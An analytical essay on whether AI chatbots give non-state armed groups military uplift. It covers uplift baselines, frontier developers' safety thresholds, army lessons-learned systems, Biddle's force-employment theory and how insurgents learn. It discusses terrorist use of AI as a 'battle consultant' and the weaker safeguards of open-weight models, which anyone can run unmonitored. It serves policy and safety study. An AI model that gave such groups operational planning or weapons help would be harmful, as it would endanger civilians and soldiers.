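# AI uplift to non-state violent actors and the knowledge advantage of armed forces

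## What do military knowledge and AI uplift mean?

Anyone with a phone and an internet connection can get technical and planning advice from general-purpose AI. That advice might narrow the gap in military knowledge between armies and the armed groups that fight them. On the army's side of that gap, an infantry battalion has several hundred soldiers and a staff, a small group of officers who are each responsible for one area, such as intelligence, operations or supply. The army's schools taught them all the same doctrine, which is an agreed account of how its units should fight together. The staff has a routine for producing a plan overnight, and if the operations officer falls ill, someone who learned the same routine takes over.

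An insurgent commander, by contrast, might have forty fighters, a phone and a chatbot. The commander can ask at any hour why a radio keeps failing or how to stretch a week's fuel over ten days, and get a fluent answer in seconds. ASIS's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* (July 2026) reports that former members of Boko Haram, the jihadist insurgency in Nigeria, described this kind of use to a Cambridge researcher. Whether the phone brings a commander any closer to having what the battalion has depends equally on what counts as knowledge and on what the commander would have done without the phone.

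### The technology and the actors

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines general-purpose AI as models or systems that can perform a variety of tasks, as opposed to those built for one function. For armed groups, this mainly means large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and produce text in reply, and agents, programs that let such a model act on its own, for example by searching the web or running code. Software that an arms maker builds to recognise tanks is not general-purpose AI.

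Developers use safeguards to stop their models from giving harmful help. They monitor use, ban accounts and train models to refuse some requests. These safeguards are weaker for open-weight models, because anyone can download the parameters and run the model on a private computer, where the developer can't monitor its use.

Non-state violent actors range from one person with a grievance to an organisation that taxes a province. Established armed forces, the standing militaries of states, have schools, staffs, doctrine and a supply system. Non-state violent actors fall short of this to very different degrees.

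A lone attacker has no colleagues, no instructor and nobody to rehearse with. The knowledge gap between a lone attacker and an army is enormous, but it matters little because lone attackers rarely intend to fight soldiers. A small cell can divide the work, but it can lose half of its knowledge in one arrest, and secrecy makes it hard to practise. Clandestine networks have specialists and can pass lessons between cells, though police might detect any message or meeting.

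Insurgencies that hold territory are better placed because they have room for camps, their veterans can live long enough to teach recruits, and they may know the local ground and people better than the army does. They tend to lack organization above the level of the small band, including staff schools, a doctrine common to all units, and supply that keeps working when particular people are absent. A state sponsor can provide some of this through trainers, manuals and intelligence, so the group's gap with an army depends on what the sponsor chooses to share. These types overlap, and a soldier who changes sides can carry knowledge from an army to any of them.

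*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) gives reasons to expect AI to help such actors unequally. Lone actors mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting, but their inexperience and the physical work still hold them back. Organised groups can turn the same information into operations by pooling skills and equipment. States, and groups with comparable resources, may gain less in proportion because they are already capable, but with their specialists and infrastructure even a modest gain can matter more in absolute terms. This reasoning is about laboratory work on biological threats, but it should carry over to ordinary fighting, where pooling skills matters at least as much.

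AI companies make similar distinctions, but between different kinds of actors. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a set of voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, has one threshold for individuals or groups with a basic technical background and another for a well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. An insurgency of several thousand fighters fits neither description well. It may have the money but not the PhDs, and most of what it wants to know is unrelated to chemistry or biology.

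### From a recipe to a capability

A bakery relies on three kinds of knowledge. The quantities, temperatures and timings in its recipe book are explicit knowledge, which someone can write down and anyone can copy and send on. Tacit knowledge is skill and judgement that come from practice and that written instructions convey only in part. The baker uses it to feel when the dough has been kneaded enough and to adjust the water on a humid day without measuring. Organisational knowledge is held in routines, roles and training, and it remains after the baker retires. It gets bread onto the shelves by six every morning, because one person orders flour on Thursdays, another lights the ovens at three, and new staff spend their first month beside someone who has done the job for years.

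An army's manuals correspond to the recipe book, a sergeant's eye for ground to the baker's hands, and the battalion staff to the arrangement that gets the bread out. A chatbot most directly provides explicit knowledge, but it may do more than recite it. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, a study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) worry that models reduce the skill, judgement or tacit knowledge a non-expert needs to turn scattered information into a plan. The worry is reasonable, but their experiment could test only part of it, because experts graded written plans and no participant had to carry out a step by hand.

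Information, knowledge and capability are also different things. Information is what is written down, such as a recipe. It becomes knowledge when a person understands it well enough to use it, notice when it is wrong, and work out why an attempt failed. A military capability is the ability to produce an effect reliably against an opponent who resists, for example by cutting off power or supplies, and who gets better at resisting with experience.

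AI researchers use the word "capability" more loosely than armed forces do, which causes confusion. Bengio and colleagues define capabilities as the tasks that a human or an AI system can perform, and how competently, in specific conditions. A model that writes a sound supply plan in a test has a capability in that sense. A group that has the plan may still have no capability in the military sense if it lacks drivers, trucks or the discipline to keep to a timetable under attack.

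The gap between information and capability depends on the task. It is extremely wide for nuclear weapons. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for deciding which model abilities need extra protection, notes that basic information about nuclear weapon design is public, but the expertise needed for a working weapon is considerable and classified, and fissile material and specialised equipment are hard to get. The gap is small for a task like keeping a pickup truck running. Most of what an insurgent commander might ask a chatbot falls between these two cases, so a single answer to whether "AI provides capability" would be wrong for many of the questions.

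### Uplift as a comparison

Uplift compares what an actor achieves with AI and what the same actor would have achieved, at the same task, without it:

uplift = P(success with AI) − P(success with the best other sources)

P stands for probability. The other sources may be a search engine, a manual, a veteran or a paid expert. No actor can make the same attempt both with and without AI, so the second term is a counterfactual that an analyst has to estimate, usually by giving AI to one group of people and withholding it from a similar group.

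Writing on terrorism often discusses uplift without considering what a group could have done without AI. ASIS, for instance, describes uplift as an improvement in capabilities or outcomes that does not require significantly more resources. This definition compares a group before and after, but an insurgency that has fought for another year and absorbed some defectors will also have improved, whether or not it used a chatbot.

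The choice of baseline alone can determine whether a chatbot appears to help. In an invented example, a group wants to keep its old trucks running through a rainy season. Its chance of success is 10% with no help, 40% with a search engine and repair manuals, 50% with a chatbot, and 60% with an experienced mechanic. The chatbot's uplift is then 40 percentage points compared with no help, 10 compared with the search engine and manuals, and minus 10 compared with the mechanic. The right baseline depends on whether the group can get a mechanic, which varies with the type of actor. An insurgency that controls a town can hire one, while a member of a secret cell may not dare to ask.

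Researchers have chosen different baselines. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) measures against open documents, search engines and ordinary software. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), an eight-week laboratory trial, the comparison group had the internet with all known AI tools blocked, including AI summaries in search results. Its members could read forums but could not post in them or seek help by email or messaging. This is a fair baseline for a secretive novice working alone, but a poor one for an insurgency, whose best alternative to a chatbot is often another person.

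Company thresholds also compare a model with the technology of a particular year. OpenAI asks whether a model gives novices meaningful help with biological or chemical threats relative to unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. For its threshold on novel weapons, Anthropic asks whether a model lets a strong team do what would otherwise require recruiting one of a few hundred leading specialists, and suggests comparing this with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

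The baseline needs a fixed date because it otherwise rises as new models are released. Bengio and colleagues define marginal risk as the risk that releasing a model adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) set out an early framework for analysing marginal risk and found the research of the time insufficient to say how much risk open models added to older technologies. Marginal risk is a sensible measure for a developer deciding whether to release a model, but it is poorly suited to the question of military knowledge. If each of ten successive models added a little to the one before, every release could look harmless, even though a group with the tenth model would be far ahead of where it would have been with none. Competition can also raise the baseline. OpenAI says that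 a rival's release of a dangerous model without comparable safeguards could increase the baseline risk, and that OpenAI might then, under certain conditions, adjust its own requirements.

Uplift can be measured as a ratio or a difference. Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio, which is performance with AI divided by performance without it. If a lone attacker's chance of success rises from 1% to 5%, the ratio is 5 and the difference is 4 percentage points. If an insurgency's chance rises from 50% to 60%, the ratio is only 1.2 but the difference is 10 points. Vaccaro and colleagues give a ratio of 5 as an example of the smallest effect worth designing a study to detect, and only the lone attacker meets that threshold. Yet an insurgency that makes a hundred attempts a year would gain ten more successes, while the lone attacker's single attempt would gain an expected 0.04. The ratio is still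 useful because it becomes infinite when the chance without AI is zero, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign that the person did not have the ability at all. For organised groups, which can already do most things to some degree, the difference is more informative.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that "uplift" implies improvement, although AI's effect may be zero or negative, as it was for the group that trusted a chatbot over its mechanic. The paper also finds that RAND, a research organisation, uses the word for any gain in human performance from AI, the UK's AI Safety Institute uses it for help to bad actors with harmful tasks, and OpenAI uses it for changes between versions of a model. It recommends that each claim specify the people, the task, the AI access, the comparison and the period. Claims also need to state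 the size of the effect. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one developer for tying its thresholds to "material uplift" without defining how much is material.

Gupta and colleagues measure how much AI helps people make a plan from scratch separately from how much it helps them improve an existing one. This distinction matters particularly for armed groups. A novice needs help making a plan, but an insurgency that has fought for ten years already has plans, so a study of beginners starting from scratch is weak evidence of what the insurgency would gain.

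### More harm, a smaller gap, a different winner

Writers on this subject often run together three claims that may each be true but need separate evidence: that AI helps a group do more harm, that it narrows the knowledge gap, and that it changes who wins. *The implications of the AI boom for nonstate armed actors*, a commentary from a 2024 series by the Washington think tank Brookings, touches on all three. It says that generative AI lowers the technical threshold for actions such as cyberattacks, that AI that helps plan an assault could reduce the tactical advantages of states, and that the success of countermeasures depends on how well security forces use the technology compared with criminals.

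Harm is a matter of one actor's results, with AI and without. The knowledge gap involves two parties. If one could put military knowledge on a single scale, which is a large simplification, then

change in the gap = what the army gains − what the group gains

A group can therefore gain real uplift from AI while its knowledge gap with the army stays the same or widens, because the army also has chatbots, and staffs to use them. Who wins also depends on numbers, weapons, money, terrain, outside support, and how long each side is willing to fight. An insurgency might learn to plan as well as a battalion staff and still lose because it lacks ammunition.

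An attacker can do harm without knowing as much as an army, because the attacker picks the time and place while the army has to guard everything at once. A person who attacks a crowd needs no staff, doctrine or supply system, and may never meet a soldier. If AI made that person's attack more likely to succeed, it would increase harm without reducing the army's lead in knowledge.

The same holds on a larger scale. *Unseen advances, quiet offensives* (Samuel, 2025) reports that Islamic State West Africa Province, a faction of Boko Haram, overran at least 16 military bases in the first half of 2025. The count does not isolate any contribution from AI, but it shows how much damage an insurgency can do to an army with stronger institutions of every kind for producing military knowledge. Overrunning a base takes superiority in one place for one night, and afterwards the army still has the schools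 that train the next garrison. For the same reason, former fighters can have found AI useful even if it is unlikely to transform terrorism overnight, which is the view of analysts and US officials that ASIS quotes from the *New York Times*.

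## How do armed forces build and keep their knowledge?

After insurgents overrun a base, the army's schools can prepare the next garrison for such an attack only if someone has collected the survivors' accounts, worked out what went wrong and revised a course accordingly. Several armies have a permanent office for this. The Canadian Army's *Army Lessons Learned Centre (ALLC)* describes one that collects, analyses and archives experience from operations and training, and uses it to support doctrine. The American system is easier to follow from start to finish because the US Army publishes its rules and many of its products.

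### How an accident becomes training

General John Wickham, then the U.S. Army's chief of staff, founded the Center for Army Lessons Learned in 1985. Its staff began by collecting lessons from mock battles at the National Training Center at Fort Irwin, California, and first collected them in combat in 1989, during the invasion of Panama (U.S. Army, 2015).

In Afghanistan, the U.S. Army used tall armoured vehicles to protect soldiers from roadside bombs. Drivers who had never handled anything so top-heavy on rough ground began to roll them over, and soldiers died. According to the Army's *Center for Army Lessons Learned celebrates 30 years of service*, the centre brought together specialists to analyse the accidents, and the Army then sent vehicles to its training centres so that troops could practise on courses built to resemble Afghan terrain. A printed warning could have told drivers that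 the vehicle tips easily, but they needed to practise in one on a slope, with an instructor, to learn how far it leans before it rolls over.

The U.S. Army's *AR 11-33 Army Lessons Learned Program* (2022) governs this work and sets out four steps: discover, validate, integrate and assess. Discovery begins with an after-action report, which senior commands encourage units to file in a shared database within 90 days of an operation or exercise. The centre also sent its own teams to major events, where its analysts could interview a unit's leaders before the unit went home. The analysts then had to establish whether a problem was general or limited to one unit.

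Problems that no single office can fix go to a forum with three levels: a working group, a council of colonels and a committee of generals. The forum can seek changes to doctrine, organisation, training, equipment, leader education, personnel, facilities and policy. It needs this range because similar problems can require different remedies. The rollovers called for driving practice, but another run of accidents might call for a different vehicle or more mechanics in each company.

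The regulation also requires published lessons to protect the identity and performance of the people and units involved. Without such protection, officers would have good reason to report only their successes.

Writers then work the lessons into doctrine. The U.S. Army's *FM 3-0* (2022) is the main manual on how its large units fight. The news site Breaking Defense calls the 2022 edition a complete rewrite, whereas most of the 2017 text came from earlier editions. In the foreword, General James McConville, then chief of staff, asks leaders to apply doctrine with judgement, assess it in training and operations, and improve it.

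Armed forces spread this knowledge through schools, where staff officers who have never met learn the same routine. The U.S. Army's *CAC Commander emphasizes influence of a field grade officer at CGSOC graduation* (2026) reports that more than 900 people, including officers from allied and partner countries, finished the ten-month course for staff officers at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, in May 2026.

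Exercises show whether units can keep to their training under pressure. At Fort Irwin a visiting brigade, a formation of several thousand soldiers, fights a resident force whose regular job is to play the enemy. The residents know the ground and have beaten many visitors. Observers from outside the brigade follow it through the battle and then lead an after-action review, in which participants discuss what they meant to do, what happened, why, and what to change. The brigade can find out, without losing soldiers in combat, that its radios fail behind a certain ridge or that its fuel arrives half a day late, and it can try again that week. The training centres report recurring problems to the rest of the Army twice a year, which starts the cycle again.

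### Where the cycle is slow or breaks

This system is thorough but slow. Under the regulation's yearly calendar, commands propose topics for study by the end of December, and headquarters publishes the plan by 1 August for the fiscal year that starts in October. Senior leaders can order a special collection at any time, but planned collection begins nine months after the deadline for proposals.

*I Saw Ukraine's Rapid Adaptation Cycle in Action* (Hoagland, 2026) reports that when Russian forces jammed a drone's signal, Ukrainian engineers often had a fix within days and sometimes within hours. An American unit with an urgent need for new equipment can wait up to a year for a first solution, and up to two years for the Army to field it fully. Hoagland blames a procurement system that judges suppliers by requirements written in advance and gives them little reward for adapting afterwards. This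 is one observer's account, and it compares field repairs with procurement, which would be slower in any country. Still, a formal system can be so slow that the enemy has made a lesson obsolete by the time the whole army is taught it.

The cycle also depends on people reporting. The U.S. Army (2016) reinforced the requirement for units to write after-action reports. Under a 2018 directive, brigades and smaller units, which do most of the fighting, no longer had to take part, although headquarters can still order reports on particular events.

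By July 2026 the Army had closed the centre. *Combined Arms Command establishes Transformation Integration Directorate* (Woode, 2026) reports that many of the centre's staff and functions moved to a new directorate, which is meant to observe problems, make changes and measure whether they worked. Its acting director, Paul Reese, thinks the full results of current work may take a year or two to appear. The U.S. Army's *T2COM CG Highlights Transformation at Fort Rucker's Aviation Leaders Forum* mentions that the Army is also building an AI search tool for its lessons. The archive is easy to transfer in a reorganisation like this, but the analysts' habits and their contacts in the units are harder to keep, and it is too early to know how many of these survived.

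### What a staff does

The lessons have to reach a headquarters that can use them. ARSOF History's *The General Staff System* lists the numbered sections of an American staff: personnel (1), intelligence (2), operations and training (3), logistics (4), civil-military operations (5) and signals (6). The intelligence officer estimates what the enemy is likely to do, and the operations officer turns the commander's aim into tasks for each unit. The logistics staff work out whether food, fuel and ammunition can arrive in time, and the signals staff work out whether units can talk to one another.

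Staff officers cannot finish their work alone. If the logistics officer finds that a bridge won't carry the fuel trucks, the operations officer needs another route, the intelligence officer has to consider who might be watching it, and the signals officer has to check whether radios work there. The *Brigade Commander's Battle Staff Handbook* therefore makes synchronisation the staff's main function and calls for each member to have a working knowledge of the others' fields. A staff with six sections has fifteen pairs of sections that can misunderstand each other.

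The same difficulty appears on a larger scale in combined arms, the practice of using infantry, artillery, armour and aircraft so that each covers the weaknesses of the others. In the First World War, infantry learned to advance behind shellfire that their own artillery moved forward in stages. If the shellfire moved too early, the defenders had time to return to their guns, and if it moved too late, it hit the attackers. An officer could read and understand this in a minute, but doing it took gunners who could keep to a timetable, infantry who trusted them enough to walk close behind the explosions, and a supply system that could bring up enough shells.

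A simplified calculation shows why practice matters. Suppose an operation needs six things to go right at the right moment. If each has a 90% chance of going right, independent of the others, all six go right only 53% of the time (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53). If rehearsal raises each chance to 98%, all six go right 89% of the time. Real failures aren't independent, which probably favours the practised unit even more, because its members notice and make up for one another's mistakes.

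### Biddle's modern system

The best-known argument that this kind of skill decides battles is *Military Power* (2004), by the American political scientist Stephen Biddle. Biddle calls the way an army uses its soldiers and weapons "force employment", and argues that since 1900 it has mattered more than either numbers or technology.

By 1914 firepower had become so deadly that large groups of soldiers could no longer survive crossing open ground. By 1918 armies had found an answer, which Biddle calls the modern system. On a small scale, soldiers use cover and concealment, spread out, and fire to keep the enemy's heads down while others move. Small units find their own way forward, and different arms work together. On a larger scale, commanders arrange their defences in depth, hold back reserves, and thin out most of the front so that they can concentrate at one point. Each element makes the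 others harder. For example, soldiers who spread out are safer from shells, but their officers can't see or shout to them, so corporals and sergeants must be able to make decisions.

If better weapons mainly harm exposed troops, then each new generation of weapons widens the gap between armies that have mastered the modern system and armies that have not, but has little effect on battles between two armies that have mastered it. So the same new weapon can look decisive against one opponent and disappointing against another.

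Biddle tests the claim in several ways, first through a close study of three battles, two of which ended differently than one would expect from numbers and technology. In March 1918 the German army broke through British lines with much the same weapons that had produced years of stalemate, and with only a modest advantage in overall numbers. In July 1944, in Operation Goodwood in Normandy, British forces with far more tanks and enormous air support failed to break through a deep German defence. In the third case, the Gulf War of 1991, a US-led coalition defeated Iraq with very low losses.

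Before that war, even the closest of the prominent forecasts overestimated American casualties by more than a factor of two, and most were wrong by more than a factor of ten. Biddle argues that the forecasters erred because they counted Iraq's equipment and paid too little attention to how badly its army would use it. He also simulated one of the war's tank battles on a computer. When the Iraqis in the simulation prepared their positions properly and arranged adequate warning of an attack, American losses rose sharply, even though the Americans kept all their technology.

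The statistical evidence is weaker. Biddle finds that standard measures of military strength, such as the size of an economy or an army, predict winners no better than a coin toss. But no large data set records how well armies used cover or coordinated their artillery, so the statistics test force employment only indirectly and are better evidence against the rival explanations than for it.

The main criticism of Biddle's theory is that concealment may be failing. Defence IQ's *Advanced ISR sensors and their impact on 'Military Power'* (2017) argued that sensors had changed enough in the 13 years since *Military Power* for the theory to need reassessment, and small drones have since become far more common. If a cheap drone can find one soldier in a hedge, hiding and spreading out protect that soldier much less than they did. This is a serious objection to the particular techniques Biddle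 lists, but it weakens the broader claim less, because someone still has to use the drones well, and the contest between jamming and repair that Hoagland saw also depends on skill. *Military Power* is also limited to fairly intense land wars for territory. An army that is excellent at fighting these may be poor at finding insurgents in a city, and Biddle took up non-state forces only in later work.

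### Why some armies can't use what they know

Not every army has adopted the modern system, even though it works well and its principles are a century old. *The Diffusion of Military Power* (Horowitz, 2010) offers a general explanation, called adoption-capacity theory. According to this theory, a state or other actor can adopt a major military innovation only if it has enough money to buy or build the technology and an organisation that can change its recruiting, training or operations to suit.

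A state can meet one of the two requirements without meeting the other. A rich state can buy fighter aircraft in a single contract and then take decades to produce the pilots, mechanics and controllers an air force needs. By contrast, the basic techniques of the modern system need no exotic equipment, but an army has to trust its junior leaders with decisions, which may upset the whole hierarchy above them.

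Horowitz's theory also implies a disadvantage for established armies, because routines that preserve old knowledge can obstruct new knowledge. A young organisation may therefore adopt a disruptive method faster than an older one with more experience. But capacity for change is hard to measure. Horowitz used a terrorist group's age as a sign of how rigid it was, and critics in an exchange published by H-Diplo/ISSF, a scholarly forum on international security, argued that size would be a better sign. The choice of measure matters because the theory explains very little if an analyst can judge flexibility only after seeing who adopted the innovation.

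Some governments could train a competent army but prefer not to. *The Dictator's Army* (Talmadge 2015) attributes this to rulers' fear of a coup. An officer who can move several units quickly and secretly against a foreign enemy can also move them against the ruler. Rulers who face a serious risk of a coup therefore tend to weaken their own armies through how they manage promotion, training, command and information sharing.

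*Different Threats, Different Militaries* (Talmadge, 2016) contrasts armies built for conventional war with armies built to prevent coups. An army built for conventional war promotes officers on merit, holds frequent and realistic exercises, lets field commanders make decisions, and encourages units to share information with one another and with their superiors. In an army built to prevent coups, winning battles can damage an officer's career. Its rulers restrict exercises, especially near the capital, and rotate commanders before they can form bonds with their troops. Officers must refer even small tactical decisions to the top leadership. They avoid sharing information with one another because a meeting about the battlefield could look like a conspiracy, and they avoid reporting bad news to their superiors for fear of punishment.

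Earlier research by James Quinlivan had reached nearly the opposite view on training, that rulers who fear a coup would want expert officers because experts understand how easily one can fail. Evidence from Saddam Hussein's Iraq supports Talmadge's view. IDA, an American defence research institute, notes that Saddam avoided realistic exercises with live ammunition for fear that armed units on the move might provide cover for a coup. He was also reluctant to send soldiers abroad to learn to use foreign weapons, in case it weakened their nationalism.

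Iraq provides further evidence because its practices later changed. *The Puzzle of Personalist Performance* (Talmadge 2013) finds that Iraqi forces fought much better in the last years of the 1980–1988 war with Iran, after Saddam came to see the threats differently and changed policy in all four areas. This is more convincing than most comparisons between states because the country and the dictator were the same, but it isn't conclusive, since Iraq also had foreign help and a great deal of equipment by then. Talmadge's other main comparison is between North and South Vietnam. The South had American weapons and advisers but a government that feared its own officers, while the North had a strong ruling party and could let its army become good at fighting.

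Coup-proofing breaks the lessons-learned cycle at nearly every step, because nobody reports failure, units can't compare notes, and the exercises that would reveal problems don't take place. A coup-proofed army may have the same manuals as a good one, but its knowledge advantage over an insurgency is much smaller than its budget or library would suggest.

### What is secret and what is only hard to do

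Much of what a well-run army teaches its officers is online. The U.S. Army's *FM 6-0 Commander and Staff Organization and Operations* (2014), since replaced by a newer edition, carries a notice allowing unrestricted distribution. The Lightning Press' *FM 6-0, Commander and Staff Organization and Operations* advertises a commercial study guide drawing on 62 pages of the manual about planning and ten about after-action reviews. The Center for Army Lessons Learned put hundreds of handbooks online, on subjects ranging from a platoon leader's first hundred days to showers and laundry.

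The Army is this open because hundreds of thousands of soldiers, reservists and allies need the same doctrine, and a manual they could read only in a secure room would be of little use to them.

Other material stays closed. The centre kept a separate site for holders of a military identity card, and *Center for Army Lessons Learned celebrates 25 years* (Bower, 2010) mentions that the centre also published on the military's secret network. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Fiscal Year 2022 Marine Corps Lessons Learned Collection Campaign Plan* describes the same split between an open and a classified site. Secrecy generally protects particulars, such as current plans, intelligence sources, equipment faults, or a particular brigade's current weaknesses. These can be very valuable to an enemy, but many go out of date. A radio frequency may be useless within a week, while the division of a staff into sections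 has lasted for generations and was never secret.

The written part of an army's advantage includes its doctrine, planning procedures, checklists, course materials and collected reports. An outsider can copy most of this with almost no effort, apart from the classified share. The institutional part is the staff that has planned together many times, the sergeants who can decide for themselves, the permanent opposing force at Fort Irwin, promotion by merit, and officers' confidence that they can report a failure without losing their jobs. The lessons database falls between the two. Its contents are text, but they are much more useful to an organisation that has people to sort general problems from local ones and the authority to change a course or a vehicle in response.

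An insurgent commander with forty fighters could download a military staff manual and appoint six of them to run the six staff sections. That would take 15% of the force away from other work, and the six would still need weeks of rehearsal in a safe place, with someone competent playing the enemy.

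## How do non-state groups learn to fight?

An insurgent commander who appoints six fighters as a staff still has to find someone competent to train them. Armies have schools for this, but a non-state group has to get help from a government, take in people who learned elsewhere, copy from written material, or learn by fighting.

### Knowledge that travels with people

A state sponsor can supply almost everything that an army's own schools supply, including instructors, equipment and a safe place to practise. The *Global Peace Index 2026 Report* (2026), an annual survey by the Institute for Economics and Peace, cites a Reuters report about a secret forest camp in western Ethiopia where thousands of fighters from the Rapid Support Forces, the paramilitary force at war with Sudan's army, reportedly trained. At a camp that size, whole companies can practise moving together, which an underground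 cell could hardly do without attracting the police.

But sponsors teach what suits their own armies. State sponsors gave Hezbollah, the Lebanese Shia movement that Iran supports, anti-tank missiles and taught it how to use them. *Aptitude for Destruction*, a 2005 RAND study led by Brian Jackson, found that using the missiles as taught exposed fighters to rapid counterattack, so Hezbollah had to develop its own methods. Sponsors can also change sides. India's intelligence service reportedly helped the Tamil Tigers, a separatist group in Sri Lanka, but by late 1987 Indian troops were fighting the Tigers, who kept whatever they had learned from India.

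Former soldiers can bring an army's knowledge to a group without any government's approval. After the American-led occupation dissolved Iraq's army in 2003, some of its officers joined the insurgency, and several later held senior posts in Islamic State, the jihadist group that captured Mosul in 2014. They knew how to plan operations, run an intelligence service and maintain a chain of command, skills that young volunteers rarely have. It is hard to say how much their army experience contributed to Islamic State's success, because by 2014 many of them had also spent a decade learning as insurgents. Saddam Hussein had also weakened the army for fear of a coup, so its officers may have been better at surveillance and secrecy than at manoeuvre.

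Los Zetas, a Mexican criminal group, began in the late 1990s, when the leader of the Gulf Cartel recruited deserters from the army's special forces as bodyguards and gunmen. The deserters had tacit knowledge of raids, weapons and communications, and could demonstrate it in person. Within about fifteen years most of the founders were dead or in prison, and recruits trained by the founders' pupils probably got a less complete version of the original training. A deserter's knowledge is also limited to the job they did, and starts to go out of date as soon as they desert.

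Foreign fighters carry skills to other wars or back home. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) cites research by the political scientist Thomas Hegghammer, who found that at most one in nine Western jihadists who fought abroad came back to take part in a plot at home. Plots that included these veterans were more likely to kill. Skill may explain part of that, but people willing to keep fighting after one war are probably also more committed than most. Because so few return, a group at home can't rely on foreign fighters to bring it skills.

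Groups also teach one another. *Sharing the Dragon's Teeth* (Cragin, Chalk and colleagues, 2007) studied 11 groups in the southern Philippines, the Palestinian territories and Colombia that exchanged technologies and knowledge to improve their operations. Such exchanges depend on trust between organisations that have good reason to suspect strangers, and RAND notes that differences in goals or culture can hinder them.

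### Learning from battle and from books

The Provisional Irish Republican Army (IRA), which fought to end British rule in Northern Ireland, decided early in its campaign to make its own mortars. According to RAND, it reportedly started from military reference books. Some early shells flew far off course and hit homes and schools, others failed to explode, and some mortars killed the people firing them. The IRA's engineers changed the designs in response to these failures, and the group eventually used its mortars to attack the prime minister's residence in Downing Street. The engineers began with explicit knowledge from the books and acquired tacit knowledge over years of failures.

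Groups that learn this way lose some of their own members. In the early years, the IRA's bombs killed more of its members than the British Army did. Jemaah Islamiyah, a jihadist group based in Indonesia, planted 38 bombs on Christmas Eve 2000. Almost half failed to go off, but the group's later bombs were much more reliable.

Chance can also mislead a group that acts rarely. Suppose a group's old method works 40% of the time and a new one 60%. If the group tries each method five times, the new one will do no better in about 37% of cases, and the group may drop it. An insurgency that fights every week soon makes enough attempts to tell which method is better, but a cell that acts once a year may never do so. RAND similarly notes that the IRA and Hezbollah, which fought long campaigns, had many more chances to make small improvements than groups that attacked only occasionally.

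Battle is also a poor way to learn because insurgents who lose often don't know why, and the people who saw what went wrong may be dead. In training at Fort Irwin, by contrast, observers can tell a brigade why its attack failed.

Manuals and online material are the cheapest way to learn, and a group can use them without meeting anyone who might inform on it. They mainly convey explicit knowledge. Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese cult, obtained plans for manufacturing a Russian rifle, but RAND judged that its previous work, mostly on chemical and biological weapons, would have helped it little in making one. Its biological programme had failed repeatedly because the cult lacked the background to use the technology. Kempkey and colleagues add that bomb-making manuals have been freely available for decades but have not produced a surge in sophisticated attacks, and the political scientist Michael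 Kenney has reached similar conclusions about online learning.

Manuals are more useful in an organisation that already has instructors. Many of the groups that RAND studied wrote their own manuals so that every recruit learned the same thing and the knowledge wasn't lost when the author died.

Better communications let people ask questions as well as read. Even so, *Network Technologies for Networked Terrorists* (Don, Frelinger and colleagues, 2007) concluded that new network technologies would make terrorist groups modestly more efficient, mainly in supporting activities, without dramatically improving their attacks. That forecast is nearly twenty years old and predates chatbots that can answer the questions themselves, so it is only a rough guide to the effects of AI.

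### Why some groups learn and others do not

Two groups with the same books and the same sponsor can get very different results. *Technology Acquisition by Terrorist Groups* (Jackson, 2001) used research on how companies adopt technology to study this problem. The 2005 study went further by treating learning as something an organisation does, and divided it into four processes: acquiring information, interpreting it, distributing it to the members who need it, and storing it so that the group keeps it if it loses any one of them.

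These steps resemble those of the U.S. Army's lessons-learned programme, but an armed group rarely has an office to carry them out, and it can fail at any of them. IRA members who fired a mortar could judge for themselves where to stand next time. They couldn't redesign the mortar, so they had to get news of technical faults to the engineers, and every message gave the police a chance to find someone involved.

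RAND lists eight traits that affect how well a group learns:

- its command structure
- its communications
- its culture
- the resources it devotes to learning
- its links to people and organisations with knowledge
- the stability of its membership
- its capacity to absorb new knowledge
- the environment it operates in

Absorptive capacity, the ability to understand something new and put it to use, matters most for technology. It depends largely on what the members already know. The IRA's first attacks with rocket-propelled grenades were mostly ineffective because nobody in the group had the relevant experience. Its later attacks went better, and the skills it gained making one weapon helped with the next. Groups that already have some knowledge therefore tend to acquire more, and an experienced insurgency will often gain more from the same manual than a new cell.

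Stable membership has a similar effect. The IRA's unit in South Armagh, near the border with the Irish Republic, kept many of the same members for years. It made fewer mistakes and suffered fewer arrests than the IRA's other brigades, and it often introduced new weapons and tactics to the rest of the organisation.

Secrecy makes learning harder. When the IRA reorganised itself into separate cells to limit the damage an informer could do, the separation was never complete, because some skills still had to be taught face to face. The study also quotes Patrizio Peci, a leader of Italy's Red Brigades, who recalled that when the group was small its members studied the mistakes behind each arrest, but that this became almost impossible as the group grew and divided into compartments.

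Loose central control can help a group find new tactics but undermine its strategy. IRA units that could act independently tried new kinds of attack, and the leadership could keep whatever worked. But some of those units also attacked while the leadership was negotiating, which effectively sabotaged its strategy. Hezbollah's tighter central control made it easier for the group to learn at the level of a whole campaign.

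Safe havens seem to matter more than most of the other traits. RAND found a divide between groups that had somewhere to experiment away from direct pressure, such as the IRA, Hezbollah and Aum, and groups that did not. But a haven isn't enough, since Aum also had money and time and still failed at biological weapons.

The evidence is useful but lopsided, because the study covers five groups or movements with a reputation for innovation and no poor learners in detail. It therefore can't show that poor learners lacked the eight traits. The study also counts a change as learning only if it benefits the group, which makes "groups that learn do better" partly true by definition. The case histories are more convincing than the list of traits, because they show at which step a particular effort went wrong.

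### States and armed groups on one continuum

If groups can learn this much, the difference between armies that hold ground and guerrillas who hide among civilians can't be as sharp as usually assumed. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nonstate Warfare*, a summary with teaching notes, Biddle argues in his 2021 book that being a state or a non-state actor doesn't determine how an actor fights. He places both kinds of actor on one continuum, with some groups already fighting more conventionally than some states.

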